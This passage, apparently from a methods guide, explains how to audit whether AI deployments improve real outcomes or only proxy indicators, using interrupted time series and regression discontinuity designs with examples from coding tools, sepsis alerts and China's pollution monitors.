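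Part of the drop in the effect from commits to releases could also come from comparing different people. The estimates for autocomplete cover 14,026 developers for commits but only 3,522 for releases, because the researchers had to drop anyone with no release before adoption. The effect on commits was 85% among the least active quarter of developers and 21% among the most active, so a more active group would show a smaller effect at any stage. Demirer and colleagues checked this and found a similar drop at different levels of prior activity.

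The final link is use by the public. New iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026. Ratings are a stand-in for use, and the total number that each month's new apps collected in their first three months stayed roughly stable. The share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months grew from 79% to 86%. Downloads of new Android apps were also roughly stable, and downloads of new Chrome extensions kept falling, as they had before. These trends have no comparison group, so they are weaker evidence than the estimates for individual developers.

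Flat use may mean that the additional apps are poor, or that people have limited time for apps and new ones are hard to find. The researchers cannot tell these explanations apart. If time is the limit, total use would have stayed flat even if every new app had been excellent. The auditor therefore needs an outcome that could have risen if the system had worked.

### Dating the deployment

The launch date in a press release is often the wrong date for the analysis. Suppose the support company announced its assistant six weeks before the launch and tried it on 10% of chats for the last four of those weeks. After the announcement, some customers may have held back easy questions until the assistant was available. If the assistant had its full 12-point effect on the trial chats, it raised the overall resolved share by 1.2 points in those four weeks. The simplest solution is to end the baseline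 before the announcement and leave the six weeks out of the analysis.

The auditor also has to define what the company deployed. If the company shortened the timeout on the day it launched the assistant, a comparison around that date measures the combined effect of both changes. That estimate can support a claim about the service as a whole, but not one about the assistant's answers. If the company changed the timeout three weeks later, the auditor has to date that change separately.

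Each model update adds another date to account for, and some updates are unannounced. Demirer and colleagues looked separately at developers who adopted Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, within three weeks of its release. The effect on their commits declined and levelled off, then rose sharply after Anthropic released a stronger model, Opus 4.5, in November 2025. Early users of autocomplete, whose underlying model did not change during the study, showed no such rise. An estimate averaged over the whole period would mix the effects of different systems. Operators can look up model versions in their logs, and outsiders can send the assistant the same questions every week and note when the answers change.

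Access and use usually start at different times. At Alibaba, agents left most of the AI's suggestions unused, so access had a much smaller effect than use. The date of access is usually the better one to use because the company sets it. People choose when to start using a tool, often when they are about to be busy, so the first weeks after adoption are a poor measure of the tool's value. Demirer and colleagues tested for this with Docker, a non-AI tool for packaging software. Commits rose by 413% in the week after developers adopted it, but in the long run they were only about 23% above the pre-adoption level. For GitHub Pro, a paid subscription without AI features, they found no lasting effect.

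### When predictions change the data

Some AI systems alter the records that an auditor would use to judge them. *Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2024) discusses a hospital system that predicts septic shock, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The system estimates each patient's risk under standard care. When it reports a high risk, clinicians are more likely to give antibiotics, and the patient is then less likely to go into shock.

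Suppose the system correctly estimates that 100 patients each have a 40% risk of going into shock without extra treatment. If none of them got it, 40 would go into shock. If clinicians treat all 100 and prevent three-quarters of those cases, only ten do. The system then appears to have overestimated the risk fourfold, although its predictions were right and it helped 30 people. An auditor who used accuracy as the outcome measure would find that it fell because clinicians had successfully acted on the predictions.

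Looking only at untreated patients does not solve the problem, because most of them have low predicted risk. Feng and colleagues show that monitoring the overall error rate in this group can considerably delay detecting that a system has become less accurate. Statisticians often correct for such selection by giving more weight to the kinds of patients who rarely go untreated. Here the weights are hard to estimate, since clinicians' trust in the system changes over time, and a very accurate system leaves almost no high-risk patients untreated.

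Their alternative is to compare outcomes over time among untreated patients with the same predicted risk. If 10% of untreated patients with a predicted risk of 10% used to go into shock and 15% do now, the system has probably become less accurate. This works if, among patients with the same prediction, whether a patient is treated is unrelated to what would happen without treatment. It also works if the two are related but the resulting bias stays constant over time.

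The support assistant can cause a similar distortion by passing difficult chats to human agents. The customers it keeps will then return less often, even if its answers are no better. The auditor should measure the outcome for all customers who contacted the company, including those passed to a human agent.

### Matching the design to the rollout

The way the system reached its users largely determines which design the auditor can use.

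| How the system arrived | Design | Data needed for both measures | What an outsider can usually get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone on one date | Interrupted time series | Daily or weekly figures from well before to well after the launch, plus a dated list of other changes | Published totals, if the definitions stayed the same |
| A score or threshold decided who got it | Regression discontinuity | Individual records with the score, the cutoff and whether the system handled the case | Very little without the operator's or a regulator's help |
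| Some places first | Synthetic control or difference-in-differences | Figures for places with and without the system, over the same periods and from well before the launch | Regional statistics, if an agency publishes them |
| People started when they chose | Matched event study, as in the GitHub research | Each person's history and start date | Public activity, where people leave traces of the tool |

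A rollout may fit several rows. The petition site Change.org introduced an AI writing tool in some places before others, so an auditor can compare places that had the tool with places that did not yet have it. A launch everywhere on one day would not allow this comparison. If a company starts with a few regions and later extends the system to everyone, the auditor can use the early regions for the main estimate and the final date as a check.

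The sample must also be large enough to detect a change in the outcome, which is often harder to measure than the indicator. In Alenezi's simulation, 12 teams were enough to detect AI's effect on how often they deployed software, but it took about 50 to detect an effect of roughly four percentage points on the share of deployments that failed. An audit of 12 teams would probably detect a change in the indicator but miss a real change in the outcome. Alenezi assumed perfect records, so real audits would need more teams.

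### What an outsider can obtain

Public traces can replace some of an operator's data. Demirer and colleagues needed confidential Microsoft records to date the use of autocomplete, but they could identify users of OpenAI's agent Codex from the names it gives to its branches (working copies of the code). Such traces are incomplete, and for GitHub's autonomous agent their public measure found only 24.2% of users. *Who is using AI to code?* (2026) needs no usage records, because it uses a classifier trained to recognize AI-written functions in more than 30 million commits by 160,097 developers.

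Under Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act, outside researchers can apply for non-public data from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Applications opened in October 2025. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and study systemic risks in the EU or ways to reduce them. A national regulator vets each application and sends the request to the platform. An academic could study a large social network's AI moderator this way, but not a mid-sized retailer's support chat.

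The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyze performance data after a system goes on the market, starting on a date that depends on the type of system. Authorities can demand documentation from the provider, but the law gives the public no general right to the monitoring data. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration publishes reports of injuries and malfunctions involving medical devices, including devices that use AI. The reports don't show how many patients used a device, so an auditor cannot calculate a rate from them alone. Auditors can also use freedom-of-information requests to get records of systems that public agencies run, although agencies may withhold trade secrets and personal data.

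None of these laws would entitle a business client to the invented support company's chat records. The client's best chance is a contract, signed before the launch, that grants access to both measures and the change log.

### Fixing the analysis in advance

An auditor who can choose among several outcomes after seeing the results can produce a shortfall by accident. Suppose five outcomes all truly rose by the predicted 7.2 points, and the estimates have independent errors with a standard error of 3 points each. The lowest of the five estimates would average about 3.7 points, 3.5 below the prediction. Choosing the indicator that rose most would widen this apparent shortfall. An operator who wants to refute the claim of gaming can instead report the outcome that rose most.

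The auditor can prevent this by preregistering the analysis, which means recording a dated plan before seeing the results. The plan should define one main indicator and one main outcome exactly, and state the launch date, the weeks to leave out, the design, the source of the historical slope and the largest outcome gain the auditor will treat as negligible. Fixing the launch date matters as much as fixing the outcome, because an auditor who instead picks the week in which the indicator jumped most will almost always find an effect.

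Most audits begin after someone has noticed the indicator rising, so the auditor usually knows something about the results before writing the plan. If the auditor has not yet seen the outcome, they can first request the data from before the launch, use them to estimate the slope and test the method, and file the plan with a public registry or a regulator. The operator hands over the later outcomes only after the plan is filed. If a problem such as a week of missing records forces a change, the auditor should report the result under both the original and the revised plan.

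## Interrupted time series when everyone gets the system at once

When a company gives an AI system to all its users on the same day, the natural design is an interrupted time series, which projects the trend from the months before launch into the months after it.

### The segmented regression

The standard tool is a segmented regression, which fits one line before the launch and another after it in a single equation:

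Y_t = a + b·t + c·Post_t + d·(t − T)·Post_t + e_t

Y_t is the measure in month t, and T is the launch month. Post_t equals 0 before the launch and 1 from the launch month onward. The other terms are:

- *a*, the level of the first line at month zero
- *b*, the monthly change before the launch
- *c*, the jump at the launch
- *d*, the change in the monthly trend after the launch
- *e_t*, the chance deviation of month t from the line

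The effect k months after the launch is c + d·k. Here b is a trend over time and is unrelated to the historical slope, which appears below as 0.6.

Suppose in the running example the resolved share was already rising by 0.5 points a month because the company kept improving its help pages. The line through the 12 months before the launch, extended to the launch month, gives 62%. The actual share that month is 74%, and it keeps rising by 0.5 points a month, so the regression gives b = 0.5, c = 12 and d = 0. The auditor fits the same model to the outcome, which had been rising by 0.3 points a month. The outcome's pre-launch line gives 70% for the launch month, and the actual figure is 70.5%.

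| Measure | Average, 12 months before | Average, 12 months after | Plain difference | Jump (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolved share | 58.75% | 76.75% | 18.0 | 12.0 |
| Share not returning | 68.05% | 72.15% | 4.1 | 0.5 |

The plain before-and-after comparison overstates the effect on the resolved share by 6 points, because the midpoints of the two periods are 12 months apart and the share was already rising by 0.5 points a month. The comparison also makes a nearly flat outcome look like a gain of 4.1 points, which the company could truthfully report to the public.

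The regression gives the same shortfall as before, 6.7 points. The plain differences give it too, since 0.6 × 18 − 4.1 = 6.7. The two errors cancel because the outcome's old trend was exactly 0.6 times the indicator's. If the outcome had been flat before the launch, the plain differences would have given 10.3 points, while the regression would still have given 6.7.

The trend terms matter when an effect grows or fades. Suppose d is zero for the resolved share but 0.3 for the outcome, perhaps because the vendor keeps improving the assistant's answers. After 11 months, the effect on the outcome is 0.5 + 0.3 × 11 = 3.8 points, and the shortfall has fallen to 3.4 points. The auditor should therefore specify in the plan how many months after the launch to measure both effects.

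### The assumptions behind the extended line

The estimate assumes that the old trend would have continued without the assistant. This is a modest assumption for the jump in the launch month, since the trend has to hold for only one more month, but an effect measured a year later depends on it much more. If the improvements to the help pages had ended at the launch, the resolved share would have stayed at 62% without the assistant, and the effect after 11 months would be 17.5 points, not 12. Percentages also cannot go above 100, so a straight line that fits well at 60% may fit badly at 90%.

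An interrupted time series requires that nothing else affecting the measure changes at the launch date. If the company introduces a shorter timeout on the same day as the assistant, more months of data do not help separate their effects, so the company's change log is a better check than any statistical test.

The company must also count the same thing, for the same kind of customer, throughout. To check this, the auditor can test whether the number of chats, their topics or the share of new customers shifted at the launch.

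The last assumption is that nobody acted on the launch before it happened. In the earlier example, a four-week trial raised the resolved share by 1.2 points just before the launch. If the auditor keeps those weeks in the baseline, they tilt the pre-launch trend upward, and the estimated jump is about 0.4 points too small.

### Noise, seasons and the number of months

If single months scatter around the line by about 1.2 points, and the deviations are unrelated, the estimated jump has a standard error of about 1.0 with 12 months of data on each side, 1.4 with six, and 0.7 with 24. With 12 months on each side, the plain comparison has a standard error of only 0.5, so it looks twice as precise even though it misses the true jump by 6 points. Splitting the same year into weeks helps to date the jump but adds little information about the trend, because each week is noisier than a month.

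Deviations in neighbouring months are often related, which statisticians call autocorrelation. A faulty product may fill the queue with hard questions for three months in a row, and those months carry less information than three unrelated ones. Ordinary regression treats the deviations as unrelated, so its standard errors are too small. With a correlation of 0.5 between one month and the next, the true standard error of a long-run average is about 1.7 times the reported one. A common check is the Durbin–Watson statistic, which is near 2 when neighbouring deviations are unrelated and lower when they move together. Newey–West standard errors allow for autocorrelation, but in short series they still tend to be too small.

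Seasonal changes can be mistaken for an effect of the launch. A shop gets many easy questions about deliveries in December, so its resolved share rises every year at that time, and a launch on 1 December would coincide with the rise. The usual remedy is to estimate a separate level for each calendar month. With exactly 12 months of data on each side of the launch, this cannot separate a jump at launch from a trend, because each calendar month appears only once before and once after. A June that is 18 points above the previous June could reflect a jump of 18 points, a trend of 1.5 points a month or any mixture of the two. A second year of data from before the launch solves this, because comparing the two earlier Junes gives the trend alone.

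The auditor can test the procedure with placebo dates, pretending that the launch happened in some earlier month and fitting the model only to data from before the real launch. If a third of the placebo dates produce an estimated jump of 2 points or more in the outcome, an estimate of 2 points at the real launch is weak evidence that the launch changed the outcome. Neighbouring placebo dates share most of their data, so 50 of them amount to far fewer than 50 independent tests.

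A control series is a measure exposed to the same outside events but not to the system. The support company could use the resolved share for its email service, where people still write every answer. If that share also jumped in the launch month, by 3 points, something other than the assistant probably raised both, and the auditor would credit the assistant with 9 points instead of 12. The control must also be free of the assistant's indirect effects. If the company moved human agents from chat to email once the assistant had taken over, email answers would improve because of the assistant, and subtracting that improvement would remove part of the assistant's real effect.

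### Why a launch date is not an ordinary cutoff

Researchers sometimes call this analysis a regression discontinuity in time, with the date as the running variable (the quantity whose cutoff decides who gets the system). The economists Catherine Hausman and David Rapson examined how well this design compares with one that uses a cutoff score, and their concerns put it closer to an interrupted time series. The name can therefore make the design sound more credible than it is.

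When a score determines who gets the system, more data can let the auditor compare people closer to the cutoff. If the company had sent customers with accounts under two years old to the assistant, for example, a larger sample would include more customers within a week of the cutoff. When everyone gets the assistant on the same date, there are always 14 days within a week of the launch. More chats on each of those days reduce some of the chance error, but all chats on the same day share the same outage or delayed shipment. To average out such events, the auditor has to include more days, and over several months the trend and the seasons matter again. An auditor with a score can also check whether suspiciously many people fall just on the favourable side of the cutoff, but counts of days can't be used this way because every date occurs once.

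The econometrician Diebold (2017), commenting on Hausman and Rapson's work, considers it fairly easy to attribute a break to an event when the window is very short, as with high-frequency asset prices. With the wide windows common in environmental and macroeconomic data, the researcher has to model both periods well enough to rule out other causes, which Diebold calls "very challenging, but not hopeless". A support chat falls in between. The timeout change would alter the resolved share within hours, but the 14-day outcome cannot break sharply if some customers make contact about the same problem both before and after the launch.

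### China's air-pollution monitors

One of the most persuasive uses of the design concerns air pollution rather than AI. China judged local governments partly by the pollution their monitoring stations reported, and local officials could influence those reports. The central government then automated the stations, on different days in different cities, so that local officials no longer handled the readings.

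In *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022) used these dates for 654 regression discontinuities in time. Reported concentrations of PM10, airborne particles up to 10 micrometres across, rose by 35% immediately after automation and stayed higher. The American Economic Association's summary of the study gives the average increase as 28.2 micrograms per cubic metre. The estimates were positive in more than 70% of cities, and statistically significant in 33 of them. Satellite readings of haze over the same places showed no matching jump.

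The switch removed an opportunity for gaming instead of creating one, so the usual pattern was reversed, and the indicator suddenly got worse while the outcome stayed the same. The study's strength comes from comparing the two series, because a change in the wind or a new power station would have affected both, and no local official could edit the satellite data. The cities also switched on different dates, so a single national event could not explain why the indicator jumped in many cities after each one's own switch.

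The satellite series matches the station readings only loosely, because satellites measure particles through the whole depth of the atmosphere while stations sample the air near the ground. It could therefore miss a modest change at street level. The automatic instruments might also read higher than the manual ones for technical reasons, but that difference should be roughly similar everywhere, and the increases varied from place to place. An earlier version of the paper, Greenstone, He and colleagues (2020), found more underreporting in poorer cities and in those with dirtier air. That pattern fits an explanation based on incentives better than one based on instruments, although very dirty air might also affect the two kinds of instrument differently.

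The false reports also affected the public. Automation led to more online searches for face masks and air filters, which Greenstone and colleagues treat as a strong predictor of purchases. Residents had apparently been buying too little protection because the official figures understated the pollution.

Automation did not end the gaming. The Hong Kong University of Science and Technology's *Public Policy Bulletin* (2025) summarizes a later study that used satellites to measure pollution across whole cities and found that automation had a small, statistically insignificant effect. Pollution fell near the monitors, but the reduction shrank steadily with distance. Local governments were apparently cleaning the air around the stations, especially in cities with pollution targets and where officials had better chances of promotion. The readings were now harder to falsify, but according to the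 bulletin they had become less representative of the city's air. An auditor who used the new station data to measure city-wide pollution would have overestimated the improvement.

### An order to double pull requests

A company-wide order also reaches everyone at once. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months. The company measured productivity as merged (accepted) pull requests per engineer per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, so the company roughly reached its target in the tenth month.

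Little of this happened when the order went out. In a model that also accounts for each developer's own use of AI, the months after the order show a rise of about 10%. The rise disappeared when the researchers added a term for how much AI-written code each developer had accumulated. They do not present either estimate as the order's effect, because everyone received the order at the same time and its effect cannot be separated from other company-wide changes after June 2025. Most developers began using Claude Code around then, and Anthropic released three stronger models in the following months. The developers also started at different times, so lining everyone up by the date of the order makes many separate jumps look like a slow climb.

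He and colleagues added a term for each of the three model releases, then one for a false release in August 2025, when no new model came out. The estimated effect of the false release was as large as those of the real ones. AI use was growing so fast across the company that almost any date in the period would have looked like a turning point.

The researchers avoided this problem because developers started using AI on different dates. They compared each developer's output before and after adoption, relative to colleagues whose AI use did not change in the same months. This is staggered difference-in-differences, a method covered later. If the order pushed everyone to submit 10% more pull requests in a given month, the colleagues' output rose too, and the comparison removes the shared increase. Output was flat before adoption, rose by about 12% when a developer started, and continued to grow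 as the developer used the tools more.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Single estimates for the whole period after adoption ranged from a 14% to a 42% increase, depending on the method. The two methods that compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted gave the smallest estimates, 14% and 18%, and neither was statistically significant at the usual threshold. The developers also chose when to start, and may have done so at the beginning of a busy project. Flat output before adoption does not rule this out.

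The study does not demonstrate metric gaming, and most of its checks are evidence against it, although the case has an announced target, a number that doubled and a burden that the number did not capture. Developers who wanted to hit the target with little effort could have split their work into smaller pieces. Instead, the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, and the share with ten lines or fewer fell from 31% to 22%. Pull requests for new features and bug fixes grew faster than those for routine maintenance. Developers worked about one more day a month, which explains at most a fifth of the gain. A response to pressure should also have appeared soon after the order and among all developers, including those who did not use AI.

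The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes, called reverts, stayed flat or fell slightly. This is reassuring about sudden breakdowns in quality but is only weak evidence against gradual ones, because someone has to notice a fault before reverting the change that caused it, and people were reading less of the code. The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so the load per reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. Automated review grew from about 19% to 84%.

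The researchers also checked whether authors had to repair their AI-written code soon after it was merged. Authors followed up with a bug fix within a week 5.3 points more often for these pull requests than for others. They also followed up with new features more often, by nearly the same amount. Faulty code should not cause new features, so the authors were simply busier. An auditor of the support assistant could use a similar placebo outcome by comparing repeat contacts about the same problem with first contacts about unrelated ones.

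Testing for a shortfall would require an outcome such as working features delivered or customers' problems fixed. He et al. had neither the company's issue tracker nor its release records, so they could not tell whether the extra lines were useful or merely wordy.

### Sepsis alerts

Hospitals that use AI to warn of sepsis often measure success by whether staff complete a required bundle of steps in time, including blood cultures, antibiotics, fluids and tests for lactate, which builds up in the blood of very ill patients. Completing the bundle is a process measure that is easy to mistake for the outcome. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* (Nguyen, Krishtopaytis and colleagues, 2026) reviews the version of the bundle that the US government uses to measure hospitals. A case fails if staff miss a single step, which gives hospitals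 a reason to work on documentation and coding as well as care. The time limits also depend on when sepsis began, and in one study chart reviewers at three hospitals agreed on that time in only 36% of cases. Patients who receive the full bundle die less often, but according to Nguyen and colleagues, researchers dispute how much of this is due to the bundle, since staff are also most likely to miss a step in the hardest cases.

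The University of California San Diego measured both compliance and deaths. In December 2022, its two emergency departments switched on COMPOSER, a sepsis model that sent alerts to nurses. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) compared 705 days before the launch with 145 days after it, covering 6,217 patients with sepsis. It used a Bayesian structural time series, a method related to segmented regression. The method lets the trend drift over time and uses other variables to help predict the outcome, here including the season, the number of patients in the department and how ill they were.

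| Measure | Before launch | Expected without the alerts | Observed with the alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bundle completed | 48.3% | 48.4% | 53.4% |
| Died in hospital | 10.3% | 11.4% | 9.5% |

Both measures improved, which is the opposite of the pattern a gaming audit looks for. Compliance was 5.0 points higher than expected, and deaths were 1.9 points lower (95% interval 0.3 to 3.5). The model predicted almost no change in compliance, so a simple before-and-after comparison gives the same answer. For deaths, that comparison shows a fall of only 0.8 points. The other 1.1 points come from the model's prediction that deaths would have risen without the system. That prediction is reasonable because the period after the launch ran from December to April and sepsis patients fare worse in winter, but the data before the launch covered only two winters, one of them incomplete and both during the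 COVID-19 pandemic.

The fall in deaths is also larger than better compliance alone could plausibly produce. Five more patients in every 100 received the full bundle. At an average risk of death of 11.4%, about 0.6 of those five would have died without it. Preventing all of these deaths would account for less than a third of the estimated effect. The alerts may have saved lives in other ways, such as by getting antibiotics sooner to patients who still missed another step. The true effect may also be near the lower end of the interval.

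A change in which patients counted as having sepsis could explain part of the fall in the death rate. The study identified sepsis partly by whether doctors ordered a blood culture and gave at least four days of antibiotics, and an alert might prompt both. The departments recorded about 7.2 sepsis patients a day before the launch and 7.9 after it. If the roughly 110 additional patients were mild cases who all survived, the death rate without them would have been 10.5% instead of 9.5%. Winter infections could equally explain the increase in patients, and recorded severity was similar in the two periods. Counting deaths among everyone who came to the emergency department would avoid this problem, but a change in sepsis deaths would be harder to detect among so many other patients.

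Boussina and colleagues acknowledge that they had no comparison group from the same months, because both of the university's emergency departments used the model. Deaths fell significantly at only one of them. Preparation, including training sessions for nurses, began about six months before the launch, so the baseline may already include some of the benefit, which would make the estimate too small.

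Other hospitals have had different results. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision-Making Workflows* (Amusa, Okunola and colleagues, 2026) describes an early-warning score that generated 175,357 alerts at two hospitals. Nurses ignored 86% of the alerts, and the score had no measurable effect on transfers to intensive care or deaths. The paper also reports that Duke University Hospital doubled its bundle compliance after deploying Sepsis Watch. Boussina and colleagues knew of no published results for Duke's patients, and the compliance figure alone cannot show whether more of them survived.

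Son Llàtzer Hospital in Palma, Spain, introduced a sepsis prediction system in March 2019. *Prospective economic evaluation of a predictive artificial intelligence model for sepsis* (Giglio, Macias-Fassio and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the hospital's cost per patient in each quarter from 2011 to 2024, a series that the pandemic disrupted. The paper's segmented regression has separate jumps and trend changes for the launch, the start of the pandemic and the period after it.

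| Term | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trend before the launch, per quarter | −€129 | −€204 to −€54 |
| Jump at the launch | −€1,550 | −€3,125 to +€24 |
| Change in trend after the launch, per quarter | +€116 | −€150 to +€382 |
| Jump at the start of the pandemic | +€5,128 | +€1,962 to +€8,293 |
| Change in trend after the pandemic, per quarter | −€2,050 | −€2,266 to −€1,834 |

Excluding the pandemic, the average cost per patient was €1,887 lower with the system than before it. But costs had been falling for years, and by the launch the old trend alone had brought them roughly €2,200 below the pre-launch average. A second analysis in the same paper, based on individual patients, estimated that costs rose by 4.7% a year apart from the system's effect. The system appeared to cut costs by 26% relative to that rising trend. The two analyses found opposite underlying trends, and much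 of the estimated saving depends on which one is right.

The steep decline after the pandemic might reflect doctors making fuller use of the alerts, or the hospital returning to normal. Giglio and colleagues accept that they cannot separate the two, and they found no comparable hospital to serve as a control. They used Newey–West standard errors because the Durbin–Watson statistic was 1.6, but these correct for correlation between deviations, not for a second cause. The hospital had only 11 months of data between the launch and the pandemic, which is enough for an auditor to estimate the jump at the launch but too little to show whether the effect lasted.

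## Regression discontinuity when a score decides who is treated

Some AI systems act only on cases whose score reaches a cutoff. An auditor can then compare cases just above the cutoff with cases just below it from the same weeks, so holidays and outages affect both groups alike. *Regression Discontinuity Designs* (Cattaneo and Titiunik, 2021) traces the method to a 1960 paper by Thistlethwaite and Donald Campbell. Campbell also warned that people corrupt social indicators.

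Suppose the support assistant reads each customer's first message and calculates its confidence, from 0 to 1, that it can solve the problem. It handles the chat if its confidence is at least 0.80, and otherwise a human agent does. Just below the cutoff, 64% of chats end as resolved, and just above it, 76% do. The share of customers who don't return rises only from 70% to 70.5%, which is again a shortfall of 6.7 points.

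These jumps are the same size as the launch effects in the previous section, but they measure the effect of having the assistant instead of a person handle a borderline chat. The slope should therefore be estimated from borderline chats too. The auditor can ask the company to run the first messages of old chats through the assistant, and estimate the slope from the chats that score near 0.80.

### The assumptions at the cutoff

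Every chat has two potential outcomes, one if the assistant handles it and one if a person does, and the auditor sees only one of them. The first assumption is continuity, which means that the average of each potential outcome does not jump at a confidence of 0.80. The averages can still rise with confidence, since easier chats score higher and end well more often whoever handles them.

A medical example shows why this is often plausible. *Regression Discontinuity Approaches to Evaluate Threshold-Guided Interventions in Observational Studies* (Cattaneo and Titiunik, 2025) discusses a study of 156,028 emergency patients with a suspected blood clot in the lung. Guidelines typically recommended a CT scan with contrast dye if a blood test result was above 500 nanograms per millilitre, and the researchers wanted to know whether the dye harmed the kidneys. Patients above the cutoff were about 60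 years old on average and those below it about 50, which would distort any comparison of kidney function, but the age gap was much smaller near the cutoff.

The second assumption is that nobody can sort cases across the cutoff. Patients cannot choose their blood test result, and support customers never see the assistant's confidence. But a vendor who earns a fee per resolved chat could add a rule that raises the confidence scores of order-tracking questions from just under 0.80 to just over it. The chats just above the cutoff would then be easier than those just below it, and the resolved share would jump even if the assistant were no better than a person.

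The third is that nothing else changes at the cutoff. If the software also closes silent chats sooner when the assistant handles them, the jump combines the effect of the assistant with that of the shorter timeout. A launch-day estimate has the same problem when the timeout changes on the same day.

### Sharp and fuzzy estimates

In a sharp design the cutoff decides every case. With X as the score, c as the cutoff and Y as the measure, the effect is

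τ_sharp = lim(x↓c) E[Y | X = x] − lim(x↑c) E[Y | X = x]

The first term is the limit of the average of Y as the score approaches the cutoff from above, and the second is the limit from below. In the example, the formula gives 12 points for the resolved share and 0.5 for the outcome.

Real systems often follow their cutoff loosely. *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (2022) uses the scores that Facebook's classifiers give to comments, such as a score for violence and incitement. Facebook may delete a comment below the threshold because users reported it, and other automated systems may keep up a comment that scored above it. (The outcome in one analysis, the number of interventions in the following seven days, leaves out violations that Facebook failed to catch.)

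A fuzzy design handles this by dividing the jump in the measure by the jump in the share of cases treated:

τ_fuzzy = (jump in Y) / (jump in the share treated)

Suppose the assistant handles 10% of chats just below the cutoff, because human agents are busy, and 90% just above it, because some customers insist on a person. The share it handles jumps by 0.8 at the cutoff. Its effect on the resolved share is 12 / 0.8 = 15 points, and its effect on the outcome is 0.5 / 0.8, or about 0.6 points. The shortfall grows by the same factor, from 6.7 to about 8.4 points.

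These larger figures apply only to compliers, the chats whose handler depended on which side of the cutoff they fell. They are valid only if no chat goes to a person because its score was high, and if crossing the cutoff affects the result only by changing who handles the chat. The second assumption fails if agents can see the score and hurry through chats marked as easy. An auditor who doubts either assumption can report the undivided jumps, which measure the effect of the cutoff rule itself.

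Division also magnifies chance error. In the kidney study, crossing the cutoff changed a standard measure of kidney function by −0.1 units (95% interval −1.2 to 1.1). The estimated effect of the scan on compliers was −0.4, with an interval almost four times as wide, from −4.9 to 4.0. Cattaneo and Titiunik point out that this result is no evidence of harm but does not rule harm out.

### Bandwidth and local lines

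Very few chats score almost exactly 0.80, so the auditor has to include some further away. Comparing averages within 0.05 of the cutoff would overstate the effect. The average chat above the cutoff scores 0.05 higher than the average chat below, so if the resolved share rises by 4 points for every 0.1 of confidence regardless of who handles the chat, this difference alone adds 2 points to the estimated jump.

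The standard solution is local linear regression, which fits a separate line on each side and measures the gap between them at the cutoff:

Y = α + τ·A + β·(x − 0.80) + γ·(x − 0.80)·A + e

Here x is the chat's confidence, and A is 1 if x is at least 0.80 and 0 otherwise. The auditor uses only chats within a chosen distance (the bandwidth) of the cutoff and usually gives more weight to the closest ones. The equation has the same form as the segmented regression for a launch date, with the score in place of time.

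A wider bandwidth reduces chance error by including more chats, but it can bias the estimate because a straight line may fit them badly. Cattaneo and Titiunik recommend a rule that picks the bandwidth from the data by minimizing the expected squared error, which also stops the auditor from choosing the bandwidth that gives the most striking result. The rule leaves some bias in exchange for precision, and ordinary confidence intervals don't account for that bias. By Cattaneo and Titiunik's rough calculation, an interval meant to contain the true effect 95% of the time would do so only about 80% of the time. Robust bias-corrected intervals subtract an estimate of the bias and allow for the uncertainty in that estimate. Fitting a more flexible curve to all the data works poorly because such curves behave erratically near the cutoff.

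The design needs a lot of data. With 10,000 chats on each side within the bandwidth, spread evenly and weighted equally, the jump in the outcome has a standard error of about 1.3 points. This is twice the standard error of a plain difference in averages, because the regression also has to estimate two slopes. The 95% interval for this jump runs from about −2.0 to 3.0, still far below the predicted 7.2.

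Rounding the logged scores can invalidate the analysis. If the log keeps only two decimals, a chat that scored 0.797 appears as 0.80, on the wrong side of the cutoff. A bandwidth of 0.05 would also contain only about ten distinct scores, which is too few to fit lines reliably. When many cases share each score, the number of distinct scores matters more than the number of cases. *A Practical Introduction to Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2023) treats one such dataset as practically equivalent to a sample of 429 because it has 429 distinct scores. When there are only a few distinct scores, Cattaneo and Titiunik suggest treating the cases nearest the cutoff as if they had been randomly assigned to a side, if that is believable, and comparing the averages of the two sides.

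### Testing for sorting and other breaks

McCrary proposed the density test in 2008 to detect sorting by checking whether the number of cases jumps at the cutoff. If 1,000 chats score within 0.005 of a 0.80 cutoff and nobody has moved any across it, roughly half should lie on each side. 520 could easily land above the cutoff by chance, but 580 almost never would. Newer versions, such as the one in *Simple Local Polynomial Density Estimators* (2018), estimate the density separately on each side and choose the bandwidth from the data.

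A jump does not always mean sorting. If the assistant tends to give its confidence as a round number, many chats will score exactly 0.80 without any interference. The absence of a jump isn't proof either, since a vendor who moved 50 easy chats up and 50 hard ones down would leave the counts unchanged. (Pile-ups just past a target can themselves be evidence of gaming, as a later section explains.)

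Checking covariate balance can reveal such a swap. The auditor runs the same regression on characteristics fixed before anyone handled the chat, such as its topic, the age of the account and the length of the first message. None of these should jump at the cutoff. If the share of order-tracking questions jumps from 20% to 35% at 0.80, the chats on the two sides are not comparable. A small sample can hide a real imbalance, so the auditor should report how large a difference the data could rule out.

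The auditor can also test false cutoffs, looking for a jump at 0.75 using only chats that score below 0.80, and at 0.85 using only chats that score above 0.80. A jump at either one suggests that the measure is uneven for reasons other than the treatment. According to *A Practical Introduction to Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2019), smoothness away from the cutoff is neither necessary nor sufficient for smoothness at the cutoff.

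Chats from before the launch offer a more direct test. People handled all of them, so if the company scores them with the assistant, neither measure should jump at 0.80. The test works only if the assistant was not trained on those chats, because training might make it unusually confident about the questions in them. The auditor can also repeat the analysis with other reasonable bandwidths and without the chats closest to the cutoff, where sorting is most likely.

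### What the jump leaves out

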